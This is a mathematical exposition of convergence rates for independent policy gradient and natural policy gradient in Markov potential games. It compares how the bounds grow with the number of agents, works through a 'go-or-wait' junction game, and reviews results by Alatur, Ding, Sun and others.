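For term B, note that Q̃ᵢ and Q̄ᵢ are averages of the same numbers, none larger than φ_max/(1 − γ) in absolute value. They differ only because some of the other agents have changed their policies. The difference between them is at most φ_max/(1 − γ) times the summed policy changes Σⱼ‖Δⱼ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute changes in probability. Multiplying by agent i's own change and adding over all agents produces the same sum a second time:

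|B| ≤ φ_max/(1 − γ)² · Σₛ d′(s) (Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ(s)‖₁)²

So B is bounded by the square of a sum over agents, whereas the lower bound on A is a sum of squares. If N agents each change by the same amount, the square of the sum is N times larger than the sum of the squares. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that this is the worst case, and it also accounts for the number of actions. An agent with |Aᵢ| actions satisfies ‖Δᵢ‖₁ ≤ √|Aᵢ| · ‖Δᵢ‖, and then

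(Σᵢ √|Aᵢ| · ‖Δᵢ‖)² ≤ (Σᵢ |Aᵢ|) · (Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ‖²)

Let K = Σᵢ |Aᵢ| be the total number of individual actions, so K = Nm if every agent has m of them. Putting the two bounds together gives

Φ(π′) − Φ(π) ≥ [ 1/(2η(1 − γ)) − φ_max K/(1 − γ)² ] · Σₛ d′(s) Σᵢ ‖Δᵢ(s)‖²

The potential cannot fall if the square bracket is positive, which requires η < (1 − γ)/(2φ_max K). Alatur and colleagues use half this limit, η = (1 − γ)/(4φ_max K), so the error can cancel at most half the guaranteed gain. If the number of actions per agent stays the same, this step size shrinks as 1/N.

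In the go-or-wait game, both uses of Cauchy–Schwarz are exact because all agents have two actions and change by the same amount. The bound on Q̃ᵢ − Q̄ᵢ is much looser. For 50 agents and η = 0.4, the bound is 100, but the actual error is about 3. The prescribed step size is 1/(8N), about 40 times smaller than 5/N, where the first update stops helping.

### From the potential to the number of updates

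Because the potential has a limited range, we can bound the number of updates by showing that each one raises the potential by at least some minimum amount while the agents are still far from equilibrium.

Alatur and colleagues show that an agent with much to gain must also move a long way. For small enough steps, any alternative policy πᵢ* satisfies

⟨πᵢ* − πᵢ, Q̄ᵢ⟩ ≤ 3‖Δᵢ‖/η

in every state. Ignoring the constants and the differences between states, an agent that could gain g changes its policy by at least about ηg. The potential then rises by about (ηg)²/η = ηg². If the Nash gap stays above ε, each update raises the potential by at least about ηε², so this can last for at most about 1/(ηε²) updates. Since η is proportional to 1/N, the number of updates is proportional to N/ε².

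The full theorem assumes exact gradients and requires that every joint policy visit every state with positive probability. With the step size above, Alatur and colleagues prove that

Nash regret(T) ≤ 12 √( 2 φ_max² κ̃ K / ((1 − γ)⁴ T) )

where κ̃ is the minimax mismatch coefficient. The regret is therefore at most ε once

T ≥ 288 φ_max² κ̃ K / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²)

Doubling the number of agents doubles this bound if the other factors stay the same, and halving ε multiplies it by four.

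For the go-or-wait game with 50 agents, φ_max = 1, κ̃ = 1 and K = 100. For these values, the theorem sets the step size η to 0.0025 and guarantees a Nash regret of 0.1 after 2.88 million updates. Agents that start by waiting and use this step size reach that regret after about 80 updates.

This number of updates also hardly changes with N, because each agent's probability of going only has to rise from 0 to 1/(2N − 1), a distance that shrinks as fast as the step size. So the game shows that the step size must shrink, but this run doesn't show that learning must take longer. Learning does take longer when some agent has to change its policy completely. For instance, suppose the agents start with slightly different policies and end up at the best outcome, with one agent always going. An agent's averaged Q-value for going never exceeds its value for waiting by more than 0.5, so one update raises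 its probability of going by at most η/4. If that probability starts near zero, it takes at least about 4/η updates to reach 1. With the theorem's step size, that is 32N updates, or 1,600 for 50 agents.

### How the linear bound developed

Leonardos and colleagues and *Gradient play in stochastic games* gave the first bounds for this setting, in parallel, in 2021. Both analyse the policy gradient itself, which multiplies each averaged Q-value by d(s)/(1 − γ). In a Markov potential game, the gradient of an agent's value with respect to its own policy equals the gradient of Φ with respect to that policy. Projecting each agent's policy separately gives the same result as projecting the joint policy. Independent policy gradient is therefore exactly projected gradient ascent on Φ, even though no agent has access to Φ.

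This lets both papers use a standard result from optimisation. If moving from one joint policy to another changes the gradient of Φ by at most β times the distance between the two policies, then gradient ascent with step size 1/β never lowers Φ. It reaches an approximate stationary point in a number of steps proportional to β/ε². Leonardos and colleagues prove that the condition holds with β = 2Nγm/(1 − γ)³, where m is the largest number of actions any agent has. The factor N has the same origin as in term B. In the go-or-wait game, the second derivative of the expected reward at the start is −1.5 for every pair of agents and 0 for each agent alone. If all the probabilities of going rise together, the terms for the pairs add up to a curvature of −1.5(N − 1).

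(The factor γ in this formula can't be right when γ is close to zero, because β would then vanish, and the go-or-wait game has γ = 0 and plenty of curvature. The step size in *Gradient play in stochastic games*, (1 − γ)³/(2K), has no such factor.)

With S states, Leonardos and colleagues obtain an iteration complexity proportional to κ²SNm/ε², with further factors for the discount and the range of the potential. *Gradient play in stochastic games* replaces Nm with K, the sum of the agents' action counts. This matters when agents have different numbers of actions. With one agent that has 1,000 actions and 99 agents that have two each, Nm is 100,000 and K is 1,198.

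It also bounds the average of the squared Nash gaps by ε², which gives the agents a practical stopping rule even though they can't tell which joint policy was best. If they choose the stopping update uniformly at random in advance, then with probability at least 2/3 the squared gap at that update is at most 3ε², so the gap is at most about 1.7ε.

The same paper compares this with centralised learning, in which one learner chooses the joint action. The centralised bound contains the number of joint actions instead of the sum K, but the centralised learner can find a global optimum. In the go-or-wait game, it would learn to send exactly one agent and earn 1, whereas the identical independent learners got stuck at 0.608.

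Ding and colleagues addressed the dependence on the number of states. To speed up learning in rarely visited states, they dropped the factor d(s)/(1 − γ) and updated on the averaged Q-values directly, a method called projected Q-ascent. This direction is not the gradient of Φ, so the standard result about gradient ascent doesn't apply. They instead had to work out how the potential changes when two agents i and j each improve their policy against the other's old policy.

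Bounding the resulting cross terms in two ways gives two bounds on the number of iterations, each for a different step size. One depends on the mismatch coefficient only through κ̃², but grows as N²/ε⁴. The other grows as N/ε², but contains min(κ, S)⁴. The second bound is a large improvement if there are many states and the mismatch is mild: with a million states and κ = 5, it replaces the factor κ²S = 25 million with 625. It can also be worse, since if κ and S are both 100, κ²S is one million and min(κ, S)⁴ is 100 million.

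Ding and colleagues combined the advantages of both bounds for games in which all agents share the same reward, proving a bound proportional to κ̃Nm/ε². They left open whether this was possible for other games. Alatur and colleagues then obtained the same dependence for all games whose total potential is a discounted sum of one-step potentials. They apply the performance difference lemma once, to the whole joint policy, so terms A and B weight the states by the same d′(s) and can be compared state by state. This step uses Q_φ, which requires a one-step potential φ, so the improvement doesn't cover every game that meets Ding and colleagues' broader definition.

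The table leaves out numerical constants and the doubtful factor γ. D is the difference between the highest and lowest values of the total potential. The row for *Gradient play in stochastic games* uses that paper's bound of κ/(1 − γ) on a slightly different mismatch coefficient.

| Result | Update direction | Bound on iterations | Growth with N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leonardos and colleagues | Policy gradient | κ² S N m D / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²) | N |
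| *Gradient play in stochastic games* | Policy gradient | κ² S K D / ((1 − γ)⁵ ε²) | N |
| Ding and colleagues, smaller mismatch factor | Averaged Q-values | κ̃² N² m² D / ((1 − γ)⁹ ε⁴) | N² |
| Ding and colleagues, faster in ε | Averaged Q-values | min(κ, S)⁴ N m D / ((1 − γ)⁶ ε²) | N |
| Ding and colleagues, shared rewards | Averaged Q-values | κ̃ N m / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | N |
| Alatur and colleagues | Averaged Q-values | κ̃ K φ_max² / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε²) | N |

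Three years of work improved the dependence on the states and the discount factor, but each of these bounds still grows at least linearly with N. They are upper bounds, so they don't rule out faster convergence. Alatur and colleagues, however, reduced the growth to √N by measuring distance with KL divergence instead of Euclidean length, which changes how the error in term B compares with the gain in term A.

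### Convex Markov games

The sum of the action-set sizes appears again in convex Markov games, a broader class than ordinary Markov games. In an ordinary Markov game, each agent maximises a discounted sum of rewards, but some goals don't fit this form. Suppose a patrol robot can move freely between two places and should spend half its time in each. If both places give the same reward, the robot has no reason to divide its time equally, and if one gives more, the robot maximises its reward by staying there. In a convex Markov game, an agent's utility can be any concave function of its occupancy measure, which records how often it takes each action in each state. This covers exploration, imitation of an expert and some forms of risk aversion.

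*Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) extends the class further by letting an agent's utility also depend on the other agents' occupancy measures, so that a team of robots, for example, can aim to cover an area jointly. It proves that every stationary point of independent policy gradient is still a Nash equilibrium. When one agent deviates, concavity ensures that a linear approximation of its utility never underestimates its gain. The slopes of this approximation act as ordinary rewards, so the known result for a single agent with rewards applies.

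If the game also has a potential, gradient ascent on it works as before. With exact gradients and a step size of at most 1/β, the average Nash gap is at most ε once

T ≥ 32 C² β D / ((1 − γ)² ε²)

where C is a mismatch coefficient and β again limits how fast the gradient changes. Barakat and colleagues remark that the number of iterations scales with K, the sum of the action-set sizes, instead of with their product. This is true as a contrast with exponential growth, but the bound they prove isn't linear in the number of agents. Their explicit formula is

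β = N^(3/2) K/(1 − γ)² · ( 3ℓ + L[ (1 + Nγ/(1 − γ))√S + S ] )

where ℓ limits the slopes of the utilities and L limits how fast those slopes change. If each agent has a fixed number of actions, N^(3/2) K already grows as N^2.5. The bracket contributes another factor of N when N is large, unless L or γ is zero. Doubling the number of agents can therefore multiply the bound by about 11, even if C and D don't change.

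Some of this growth comes from the proof rather than the games. Barakat and colleagues bound the change in each agent's part of the gradient, then add the N bounds. But the parts are perpendicular, so the length of the whole is the square root of the sum of their squares. Combining the bounds this way would save a factor of √N.

An agent also can't learn independently if its utility depends on where the others spend their time, because it can't compute its gradient from its own experience alone. Barakat and colleagues have the agents broadcast their estimated occupancy measures before each update, and their policies too if the utilities depend directly on those policies. Agents whose utilities depend only on their own occupancy measures don't need to communicate, and neither do agents in ordinary Markov games.

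## How does the natural policy gradient cut the growth to a square root?

Projected Q-ascent applies the same penalty to a 0.1 rise in a probability whether it starts from 0.001 or from 0.4. In the go-or-wait game, these changes have very different effects. If 50 agents all raise their probability of going from 0.001 to 0.101, an almost empty junction now has about five agents in it. If they raise it from 0.4 to 0.5, they collide both before and after the change. The natural policy gradient uses KL divergence as its penalty, which is about 18 times larger for the first change than for the second.

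### The multiplicative update

In each state, agent i multiplies the probability of each action by an exponential of its averaged Q-value:

πᵢ′(a | s) = πᵢ(a | s) exp(η Q̄ᵢ(s, a; π)) / Zᵢ(s)

where Zᵢ(s) rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If one action's averaged Q-value is 0.5 higher than another's and η = 0.4, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of e^0.2 ≈ 1.22, whatever it was before.

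This is policy mirror descent with KL divergence as the distance. The new policy is the distribution q that maximises

⟨q, Q̄ᵢ⟩ − KL(q ‖ πᵢ)/η, where KL(q ‖ πᵢ) = Σₐ q(a) log( q(a)/πᵢ(a) )

Because the probabilities must sum to 1, the derivative with respect to each q(a) must equal the same constant λ at the maximum:

Q̄ᵢ(a) − [ log( q(a)/πᵢ(a) ) + 1 ]/η = λ

Solving for q(a) gives πᵢ(a) exp(η Q̄ᵢ(a)) times a constant, which is the update above.

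The name "natural policy gradient" comes from another derivation. Suppose each agent stores one number per state and action and makes its action probabilities proportional to the exponentials of these numbers. The ordinary gradient with respect to such a number is d(s) πᵢ(a | s) Āᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ), where the averaged advantage Āᵢ is the averaged Q-value minus the agent's value in that state. This gradient is tiny for rare states and rare actions. The natural gradient multiplies it by the inverse of the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the stored numbers affect the policy, and this cancels both d(s) and πᵢ(a | s). Fox, McAleer and colleagues showed in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Always Converges in Markov Potential Games* (2021) that the agents can do this independently. Because they randomise separately, the Fisher matrix of the joint policy splits into one block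 per agent, so N separate natural gradient steps equal one natural gradient step on the total potential Φ.

The update cannot raise an action's probability from zero, so agents that all start by waiting, as they did in the earlier runs of the go-or-wait game, would never go. The theorems therefore require every action to have positive probability at the start.

### One step in the go-or-wait game

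Suppose 50 agents each go with probability 0.001, and η = 0.4. An agent that goes earns 1 if none of the other 49 goes, which has probability 0.999⁴⁹ ≈ 0.952. An agent that waits earns 0.5 if nobody else goes and 1 if exactly one other agent does, so it earns 0.476 + 0.047 = 0.523 on average. Going is better by 0.429, so the update multiplies the odds of going by exp(0.4 × 0.429) ≈ 1.19, and the probability rises to about 0.0012. A projected step from the same policies and η raises it to 0.087, so on average more than four agents then go at once.

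| Update | New probability of going | Expected gain (A) | Error from moving at once (B) | Actual change in reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projected Q-ascent | 0.0869 | 1.844 | −2.311 | −0.467 |
| Natural policy gradient | 0.0012 | 0.0040 | −0.0001 | 0.0040 |

The KL penalty explains the difference. An agent that moved from 0.001 to 0.087 would expect to gain 0.037. That is more than the Euclidean penalty of 0.018, so the move looks worthwhile under that penalty, but it is far less than the KL penalty of 0.76.

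The natural policy gradient starts slowly but doesn't overshoot. After 20 updates, the probability of going is 0.0078 and the expected reward is 0.604, close to the symmetric equilibrium's 0.608. If the agents had started with a probability of one in a million, they would have needed about 35 updates just to reach 0.001.

In this game, the natural policy gradient's step size η hardly needs to shrink as the number of agents N grows. If the agents stay identical, small displacements from the symmetric equilibrium die out under projected Q-ascent only if η is below about 0.13 for 50 agents, and this limit falls as 1/N. For the natural policy gradient, the limit is about 6.6 for any large N, because the equilibrium probability falls as 1/(2N) and the update changes small probabilities by correspondingly small amounts. A general theorem must also cover less favorable games, and the best proofs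 so far require a step size proportional to 1/√N.

### The line where N becomes √N

Alatur and colleagues again split the change in the potential into A, the gains from agents moving alone, and B, the error from agents moving together, but this time the proof measures the two terms differently.

For term A, take the logarithm of the update. Using advantages in place of Q-values changes nothing, because the rescaling removes any constant. This gives

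Āᵢ(s, a) = (1/η) [ log( πᵢ′(a | s)/πᵢ(a | s) ) + log Zᵢ(s) ], with Zᵢ(s) = Σₐ πᵢ(a | s) exp(η Āᵢ(s, a))

Now average both sides over the new policy. The logarithm of the ratio becomes the KL divergence between the new and the old policy. The average advantage under the old policy is zero, so the left side is exactly agent i's contribution to A. Adding over agents and states gives

A = 1/(η(1 − γ)) · Σₛ d′(s) [ KL(π′ ‖ π) + Σᵢ log Zᵢ(s) ]

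where KL(π′ ‖ π) compares the new and old distributions of the joint action in state s. It equals the sum of the agents' individual divergences, because KL divergence adds up over independent agents. Neither part of the bracket is ever negative.

Term B takes four steps.

1. **Total variation.** Let yᵢ = ‖Δᵢ(s)‖₁ be the total change in agent i's own probabilities. Let xᵢ be the total change in the probabilities of the others' joint actions when agents 1 to i − 1 have already switched. (Both are twice the total variation distance, which is the largest change in the probability of any event.) Agent i's averaged Q-values can then be wrong by at most xᵢ φ_max/(1 − γ), so

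   |B| ≤ φ_max/(1 − γ)² · Σₛ d′(s) Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ

2. **Young's inequality.** For any positive weight w, xy ≤ x²/(2w) + wy²/2. Choosing w = √N gives

   xᵢyᵢ ≤ xᵢ²/(2√N) + √N yᵢ²/2

3. **Pinsker's inequality.** The square of a total change in probability is at most twice the KL divergence. So xᵢ² is at most twice the divergence of the agents that have already switched, and yᵢ² is at most twice agent i's own divergence.

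4. **Additivity.** The divergence of the agents that have already switched is the sum of their individual divergences, so it cannot exceed KL(π′ ‖ π). Adding over all N agents gives

   Σᵢ xᵢyᵢ ≤ (N/√N) KL(π′ ‖ π) + √N KL(π′ ‖ π) = 2√N KL(π′ ‖ π)

N becomes √N in this last line. The xᵢ² part includes the whole divergence once for each agent, which produces the factor N, while the yᵢ² part includes it only once in total. With a general weight w, the sum would be (N/w + w) KL(π′ ‖ π), which is smallest at w = √N.

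The balancing only helps because xᵢ² is at most twice the total divergence, however many agents have switched. The Euclidean proof bounded xᵢ by adding up the other agents' changes, which gives far too large a bound when many agents each change a little. Suppose 100 agents each raise the probability of some action from 0.50 to 0.51. Each agent's total change is 0.02, so the sum is 2, the largest value possible, which would mean that the distributions of joint actions before and after the update don't overlap at all. Each agent's KL divergence is only 0.0002, which makes 0.02 in total, so Pinsker's inequality gives a bound of √(2 × 0.02) = 0.2. The true value is about 0.16, which is small because on average only one more agent chooses the action, while chance alone typically moves that number by about five.

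Projected Q-ascent can't use this argument. It can raise a probability from zero, and the KL divergence of such a step is infinite.

Putting A and B together gives

Φ(π′) − Φ(π) ≥ [ 1/(η(1 − γ)) − 2φ_max√N/(1 − γ)² ] · Σₛ d′(s) KL(π′ ‖ π) + 1/(η(1 − γ)) · Σₛ d′(s) Σᵢ log Zᵢ(s)

If η is at most (1 − γ)/(2φ_max√N), the square bracket isn't negative and the potential cannot fall. (Alatur and colleagues have φ_max√N in the bracket where this version has 2φ_max√N, because their proof drops the factor of 2 in Pinsker's inequality. Their theorem survives, since it uses only half the step size that their version would allow.)

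For 50 agents with φ_max = 1 and γ = 0, this step size is 0.071, compared with 0.0025 in the Euclidean theorem. Multiplying the number of agents by 100 would divide this step size by 10 and the Euclidean one by 100.

In 2022, Zhang, Mei and colleagues had already bounded the same natural policy gradient with a factor of N, and Cen, Chen and Chi had used similar techniques to get √N in static potential games with an extra entropy term. Alatur and colleagues combined the two, so their improvement over the earlier bound for Markov potential games comes from a sharper estimate of term B, which justifies larger steps.

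### From the potential to Nash regret

It remains to show that log Zᵢ is large whenever agent i has much to gain. Suppose agent i's best action has advantage g and the agent plays it with probability at least c. The advantages average to zero under the current policy, so the other actions must be slightly worse than average. Because the exponential function curves upwards, this spread in advantages makes Zᵢ larger than 1, and for small steps log Zᵢ is at least about c(ηg)²/3. The potential therefore rises by about cηg² per update, up to constants and the effect of states. For projected Q-ascent, the rise was ηg², without the factor c.

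While the Nash gap stays above ε, this can continue for at most about 1/(cηε²) updates. Since η is proportional to 1/√N, the number of updates is proportional to √N/(cε²). With all factors, Alatur and colleagues' theorem of 2024 sets η = (1 − γ)/(2φ_max√N) and proves that

Nash regret(T) ≤ √( 12 φ_max² κ̃ √N / ((1 − γ)⁴ c T) )

so the regret is at most ε once

T ≥ 12 φ_max² κ̃ √N / ((1 − γ)⁴ c ε²)

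Here κ̃ is the minimax mismatch coefficient, and c, the best-action probability, is the smallest probability that any agent gives to its currently best actions in any state at any iteration. The sizes of the action sets no longer appear, though c can be very small. If nothing else changes, 100 times as many agents need at most 10 times as many updates.

Like the Euclidean theorem, this theorem assumes exact gradients and that every joint policy visits every state with positive probability. It also assumes that the fixed points of the update are isolated, meaning that no fixed point has others arbitrarily close to it. A joint policy is a fixed point if, in every state, each action an agent uses has an averaged advantage of zero.

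The requirement that fixed points be isolated is easy to violate. In the go-or-wait game with three or more agents, suppose two agents always go. The reward is then zero whatever a third agent does, so any probability of going that the third agent chooses gives a fixed point, and these points form a continuous line. A rule like "any collision earns nothing" produces such ties, although rewards drawn at random almost never would.

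The proof uses isolation to guarantee that c is positive, so the bound also holds without isolation for any run in which c is positive. In the run that starts at 0.001, going remains the better action while its probability rises, so c = 0.001. For a regret of 0.1, the theorem's bound is then 8.5 million updates, but with the theorem's step size the agents need only about 330. Each update adds η times the difference between the two averaged Q-values to the logarithm of the odds of going. That logarithm rises by 2.32 between 0.001 and the equilibrium at 1/99, so the differences add up to 2.32/η = 2.32/0.071 ≈ 33. The Nash gaps are slightly smaller than the differences, so their average falls to 0.1 after about 330 updates.

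### Does the last policy converge?

Like the Euclidean theorem, this one bounds only the average Nash gap. Alatur and colleagues leave open whether a guarantee can be proved for the last policy.

Fox and colleagues had already proved in 2021 that the policies converge to a Nash equilibrium in the limit. Their theorem uses a constant step size, but gives no bound on the number of updates. The step size must be below

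(1 − γ)³ / (27 N² m² M)

where m is the largest number of actions any agent has and M is a mismatch coefficient that compares how often two joint policies visit the same state. For 50 agents with two actions and a single state, the limit is about 0.000004. Some limit is unavoidable: Fox and colleagues point to earlier work showing that multiplicative weights, the static version of the update, can behave chaotically in potential games if the steps are large.

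Their proof first shows that the potential never falls, so it must approach some limit. This isn't enough, because some fixed points of the update are not equilibria. In the go-or-wait game, everyone waiting is a fixed point, although any agent would gain 0.5 by going. Multiplicative updates can't converge to such a point from a policy that uses every action. Near it, the neglected action has a positive advantage, so each update raises its probability instead of letting it shrink to zero. (According to Alatur and colleagues, this result also needs an assumption about the fixed points.)

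### Fewer updates for high accuracy

All the finite bounds described so far grow as 1/ε² or faster. Sun and colleagues proved a bound of order 1/ε in 2023, also with a factor of √N. It depends on the suboptimality gap δ, the smallest difference, across all agents and states, between an agent's best and second-best averaged Q-values. Actions that tie for best count as one.

Their treatment of term B is especially neat in static games. They use the KL divergence in both directions, from the old policy to the new and from the new to the old. For the natural policy gradient, the two divergences add up to exactly η times the expected gain A. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the error is then at most η√N times the expected gain, and

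φ(π′) − φ(π) ≥ (1 − η√N) A

With η = 1/(2√N), every update therefore achieves at least half the gain that the agents would expect from moving alone.

The rate in ε improves because of a different comparison. Each update multiplies the odds of an agent's best actions against any other action by at least e^(ηδ). Sun and colleagues show that the agents' expected gains from one update therefore add up to at least a fraction

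1 − 1/(1 + c(e^(ηδ) − 1))

of what they would expect if each switched completely to its best actions. For small steps this fraction is about cηδ. The potential thus rises in proportion to the Nash gap g, not to g², and when g is small this is a much larger rise. For static games, the result is

Nash regret(T) ≤ (2φ_max/T) · (1 + 2√N/(cδ_T))

where δ_T is the smallest suboptimality gap during the first T updates. Take 100 agents with φ_max = 1, c = 0.1 and δ_T = 0.1. For ε = 0.01, this bound allows about 400,000 updates, whereas the 1/ε² bound allows 12 million. In general, Sun and colleagues' bound is the better one in a static game with φ_max = 1 if δ_T is more than about a third of ε. If two actions are almost tied at any point in the run, it can be far worse.

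Near-ties during learning are hard to rule out, since the best action may change as the other agents adapt. Sun and colleagues therefore also prove a version that depends on the gap only in the limit. If the fixed points are isolated, the policies converge, and they assume that the suboptimality gap then converges to some δ* > 0. After some number of updates K′, the gap stays above δ*/2. For Markov potential games this gives

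Nash regret(T) ≤ 2Mφ_max/((1 − γ)T) · ( 1 + 4√N φ_max/(cδ*(1 − γ)) + K′ )

where M is now the largest value of 1/d(s) over all joint policies and states.

The theorem guarantees a finite K′ but does not bound its size or how quickly it may grow with N. The agents could spend a million updates passing through near-ties before the fast phase begins. The √N growth therefore applies only to the later phase of learning, whereas Alatur and colleagues' bound applies from the first update.

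However, fast convergence doesn't require δ* > 0. In the go-or-wait run, going and waiting are equally good at the symmetric equilibrium, so the suboptimality gap δ* is 0. Yet the Nash gaps add up to only about 33 however long the run continues, so the average gap after T updates is at most about 33/T. Reaching an average gap of ε therefore takes on the order of 1/ε updates.

### Experiments with a fixed number of agents

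Sun and colleagues tested the natural policy gradient in two games. In the first, three agents with three, four and five actions share a reward, drawn uniformly at random for each of the 60 joint actions. The comparison included projected gradient ascent, projected Q-ascent and two regularised versions of the natural policy gradient, which add a term that discourages very small probabilities. Under every algorithm, the agents start from uniform policies and use a step size of 0.1. The regularised versions did well at first but didn't reach an exact equilibrium. Under the unregularised version, the probability of the best actions rose towards 1, and the suboptimality gap settled at a positive value, as the theory assumes. In a further set of constructed examples, convergence was faster when the gap was larger.

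The second game has eight agents, four facilities and two states, "safe" and "distancing". An agent's reward is the facility's weight times the number of other agents that choose it, so agents earn more by crowding together. If more than half of them choose the same facility, the game enters the distancing state, where rewards are lower. If they spread out evenly, the game returns to the safe state. The agents estimated their values from batches of 20 trajectories of 20 steps each, with γ = 0.99. The natural policy gradient came closest to the equilibrium policies in the fewest updates, followed by ordinary policy gradient with the same exponential form of policy.

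The speed comparison is not entirely even. In the eight-agent game, Sun and colleagues searched for the best step sizes for these two methods but took the step size for the projected methods from earlier papers. In the three-agent game, all methods used a step size of 0.1, but this isn't equivalent across methods because a projected step adds 0.1 times the averaged Q-values to the probabilities, while a natural step adds it to their logarithms.

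A later set of experiments concerns games that change in response to the agents' policies. For example, an AI assistant may gradually change its users' preferences, which then affects its future rewards and those of competing assistants. Sahitaj, Sasnauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games*, call such changes performative effects. They look for joint policies from which no agent would gain by deviating in the environment that those same policies have produced. For the natural policy gradient, with one-step potentials between 0 and 1, the average gain from deviating is at most ε once

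T ≥ 3κ̃ ( √N/(1 − γ) + √2 Mω ) / ( c(1 − γ)³ ε² )

Here ω measures how sensitive the agents' values are to performative effects, and M is again the largest value of 1/d(s). These effects add a term to √N instead of multiplying it, and more updates can make their contribution as small as desired. The corresponding bound for projected Q-ascent contains a performative error that grows roughly as N² and does not shrink with more updates.

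(The step size given for this theorem cannot be right as printed. It is a sum in which one part is proportional to 1/ω, so it would allow arbitrarily large steps as the performative effects vanish.)

Sahitaj and colleagues ran the algorithms on a version of the distancing game and on a congestion game in which agents travel through a network. Both games changed in response to the deployed policies, and the agents estimated their gradients from play. The natural policy gradient typically settled in fewer rounds than the projected method, across 10 random seeds in the first game and 5 in the second. Regularisation made it settle faster still, but sometimes left the agents with more to gain by deviating. Strong performative effects slowed the projected methods, and in the distancing game they kept moving within a region instead of settling at one point.

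The curves in this comparison show the distance between the current policy and the average of the last ten policies in the same run. This measures how quickly learning settles, but an algorithm can settle quickly at a policy far from equilibrium.

None of these comparisons can test the √N growth. Comparing a game with three agents to one with eight can't show how the number of updates grows, since the games differ in every other respect too. Sahitaj and colleagues vary the step size and the strength of the performative effects, which doesn't test the effect of the number of agents. A proper test would run the same family of games with, say, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents, tune each algorithm separately at each size, and count the updates needed to bring the Nash gap below a fixed ε. It would also have to record c, because a change in c as agents are added could obscure √N growth or produce the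 appearance of it. Even then, the result would hold only for that family of games, while the theorem covers the worst case.

### Has anyone improved on √N?

Sahitaj and colleagues' 2025 bound keeps the √N. In a September 2026 literature review, Etesami discusses many later results on Markov potential games, including extensions to average rewards, constraints and learning from single observed costs, but credits only Alatur and colleagues with a better dependence on the number of agents. This is weak evidence that √N is still the best known bound, because Etesami compares the results mainly by what agents observe and whether they learn online, not by how the bounds grow with N.

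## What do the constants in these bounds hide?

The linear bound for projected Q-ascent contains K, the total number of individual actions. The square-root bound for the natural policy gradient instead contains the best-action probability c, which depends on how many actions the agents have. Both bounds also contain φ_max², and in some games φ_max grows with the number of agents.

### Action sets return through c

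Suppose every agent starts with a uniform policy over m actions, and at least one agent has a single best action at that point. This agent plays its best action with probability 1/m, so c, the smallest such probability in the whole run, is at most 1/m. The square-root bound is therefore at least proportional to m√N, compared with mN for the linear bound.

Take a game with one state, γ = 0, φ_max = 1, 100 agents with ten actions each, and a target accuracy of ε = 0.1. Then K = 1,000 and the mismatch coefficient is 1. Alatur and colleagues' two theorems give:

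- Projected Q-ascent: 288 × 1,000 / 0.1² = 28.8 million updates
- Natural policy gradient: 12 × √100 / (c × 0.1²) = 12,000/c updates

With a uniform start and a unique best action, c can be at most 0.1. At that value, the second bound is 120,000, 240 times smaller than the first. The two bounds are equal at c = 1/2,400, or about 0.0004. For other numbers of agents and actions, the natural policy gradient has the smaller bound when c is above 1/(24m√N).

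If c falls faster than 1/√N as agents are added, the "square-root" bound grows faster than the linear one. This happens in the go-or-wait game. At its symmetric equilibrium, each agent goes with probability 1/(2N − 1). If the agents start below this probability, going is their best action until they reach it, so c is below 1/(2N − 1). If they start at 1/(4N), for example, then c = 1/(4N) and the bound for the natural policy gradient becomes 48N^1.5/ε², which exceeds the linear bound when there are more than 144 agents.

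With 100 agents and the theorem's step size of 0.05, the average Nash gap falls to 0.1 after about 140 updates, whereas the bound is 4.8 million updates. Learning was also much faster than the bound in the earlier run with 50 agents.

### How c falls during learning

Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Decentralized Softmax Gradient Play*, adapted c from single-agent theory, where it is the probability of the optimal action. With several agents, the optimal action depends on what the others do, so they used the action that is best against the others' current policies. This action can change from one update to the next.

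A tiny c means that learning passed close to a fixed point that isn't an equilibrium, such as everyone waiting in the go-or-wait game. At any fixed point of the natural policy gradient, all the actions that an agent uses in a state are equally good. The agent therefore plays its best actions with probability 1 if the actions it uses are the best available, and with probability 0 if some unused action is better.

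Starting from uniform policies doesn't prevent this. In the example with 100 agents and a step size of 0.05, suppose one action is worse than another by 0.5 for the first 1,000 updates. Its odds against the other action shrink by a factor of e^(0.05 × 0.5 × 1,000) = e²⁵, so its probability falls to about 10⁻¹¹. If the other agents then change their policies so that this action becomes the best, c is at most about 10⁻¹¹, and the bound exceeds 10¹⁴ updates.

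Recovery is much faster than that. If the action is now better by 0.5, the logarithm of its odds rises as fast as it fell, so the agent needs about 1,000 more updates. The delay is proportional to log(1/c), but the bound contains 1/c, so it is far too large for a single reversal like this one.

Zhang and colleagues observed such a stall in a one-state game in which two agents, with three and two actions, share a reward and start from uniform policies. Between roughly the 100th and 400th updates, natural policy gradient barely changed the policies. Both c and the gradient were close to zero, but the Nash gap was not. The researchers designed the game to show this effect and used a step size of 5, whereas their theorem gives 0.25 for two agents and a potential between 0 and 1. The experiment shows that stalls can happen, but not how common they are at the step sizes in the theorems.

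With a single agent, the natural policy gradient has a bound without c. According to Sun and colleagues, c matters again with several agents because an agent's natural gradient corrects for its own small action probabilities but cannot correct for other agents'. If an action is valuable only in combination with something another agent almost never does, its averaged Q-value gives the agent little reason to use it more.

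### Removing c with a log barrier

One remedy is to penalise small probabilities directly. Zhang and colleagues add a log barrier to each agent's objective:

Vᵢ(π) + λ Σ log πᵢ(a | s)

where the sum runs over all states and all of agent i's actions. The logarithm tends to minus infinity as a probability tends to zero, so a policy that almost never uses some action scores very badly. Each agent's penalty depends only on its own policy, so the agents can still learn independently.

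With this term, the natural policy gradient keeps every action's probability above a fixed minimum. In the example with 100 agents, the theorem sets λ = ε/(2m) = 0.005, and no probability falls below about 0.0012. Since c can't become arbitrarily small, it disappears from the bound, which becomes proportional to

N m (φ_hi − φ_lo) M² / ε²

where φ_hi and φ_lo are the highest and lowest values of the one-step potential, and M is the largest value of 1/d(s). The number of actions m is back, and so is the linear growth with N. With the theorem's constants, the bound for the example is about 44 million updates, which is worse than the 28.8 million for projected Q-ascent. The guarantee no longer depends on the path that learning takes, but it has lost the advantage over the Euclidean method.

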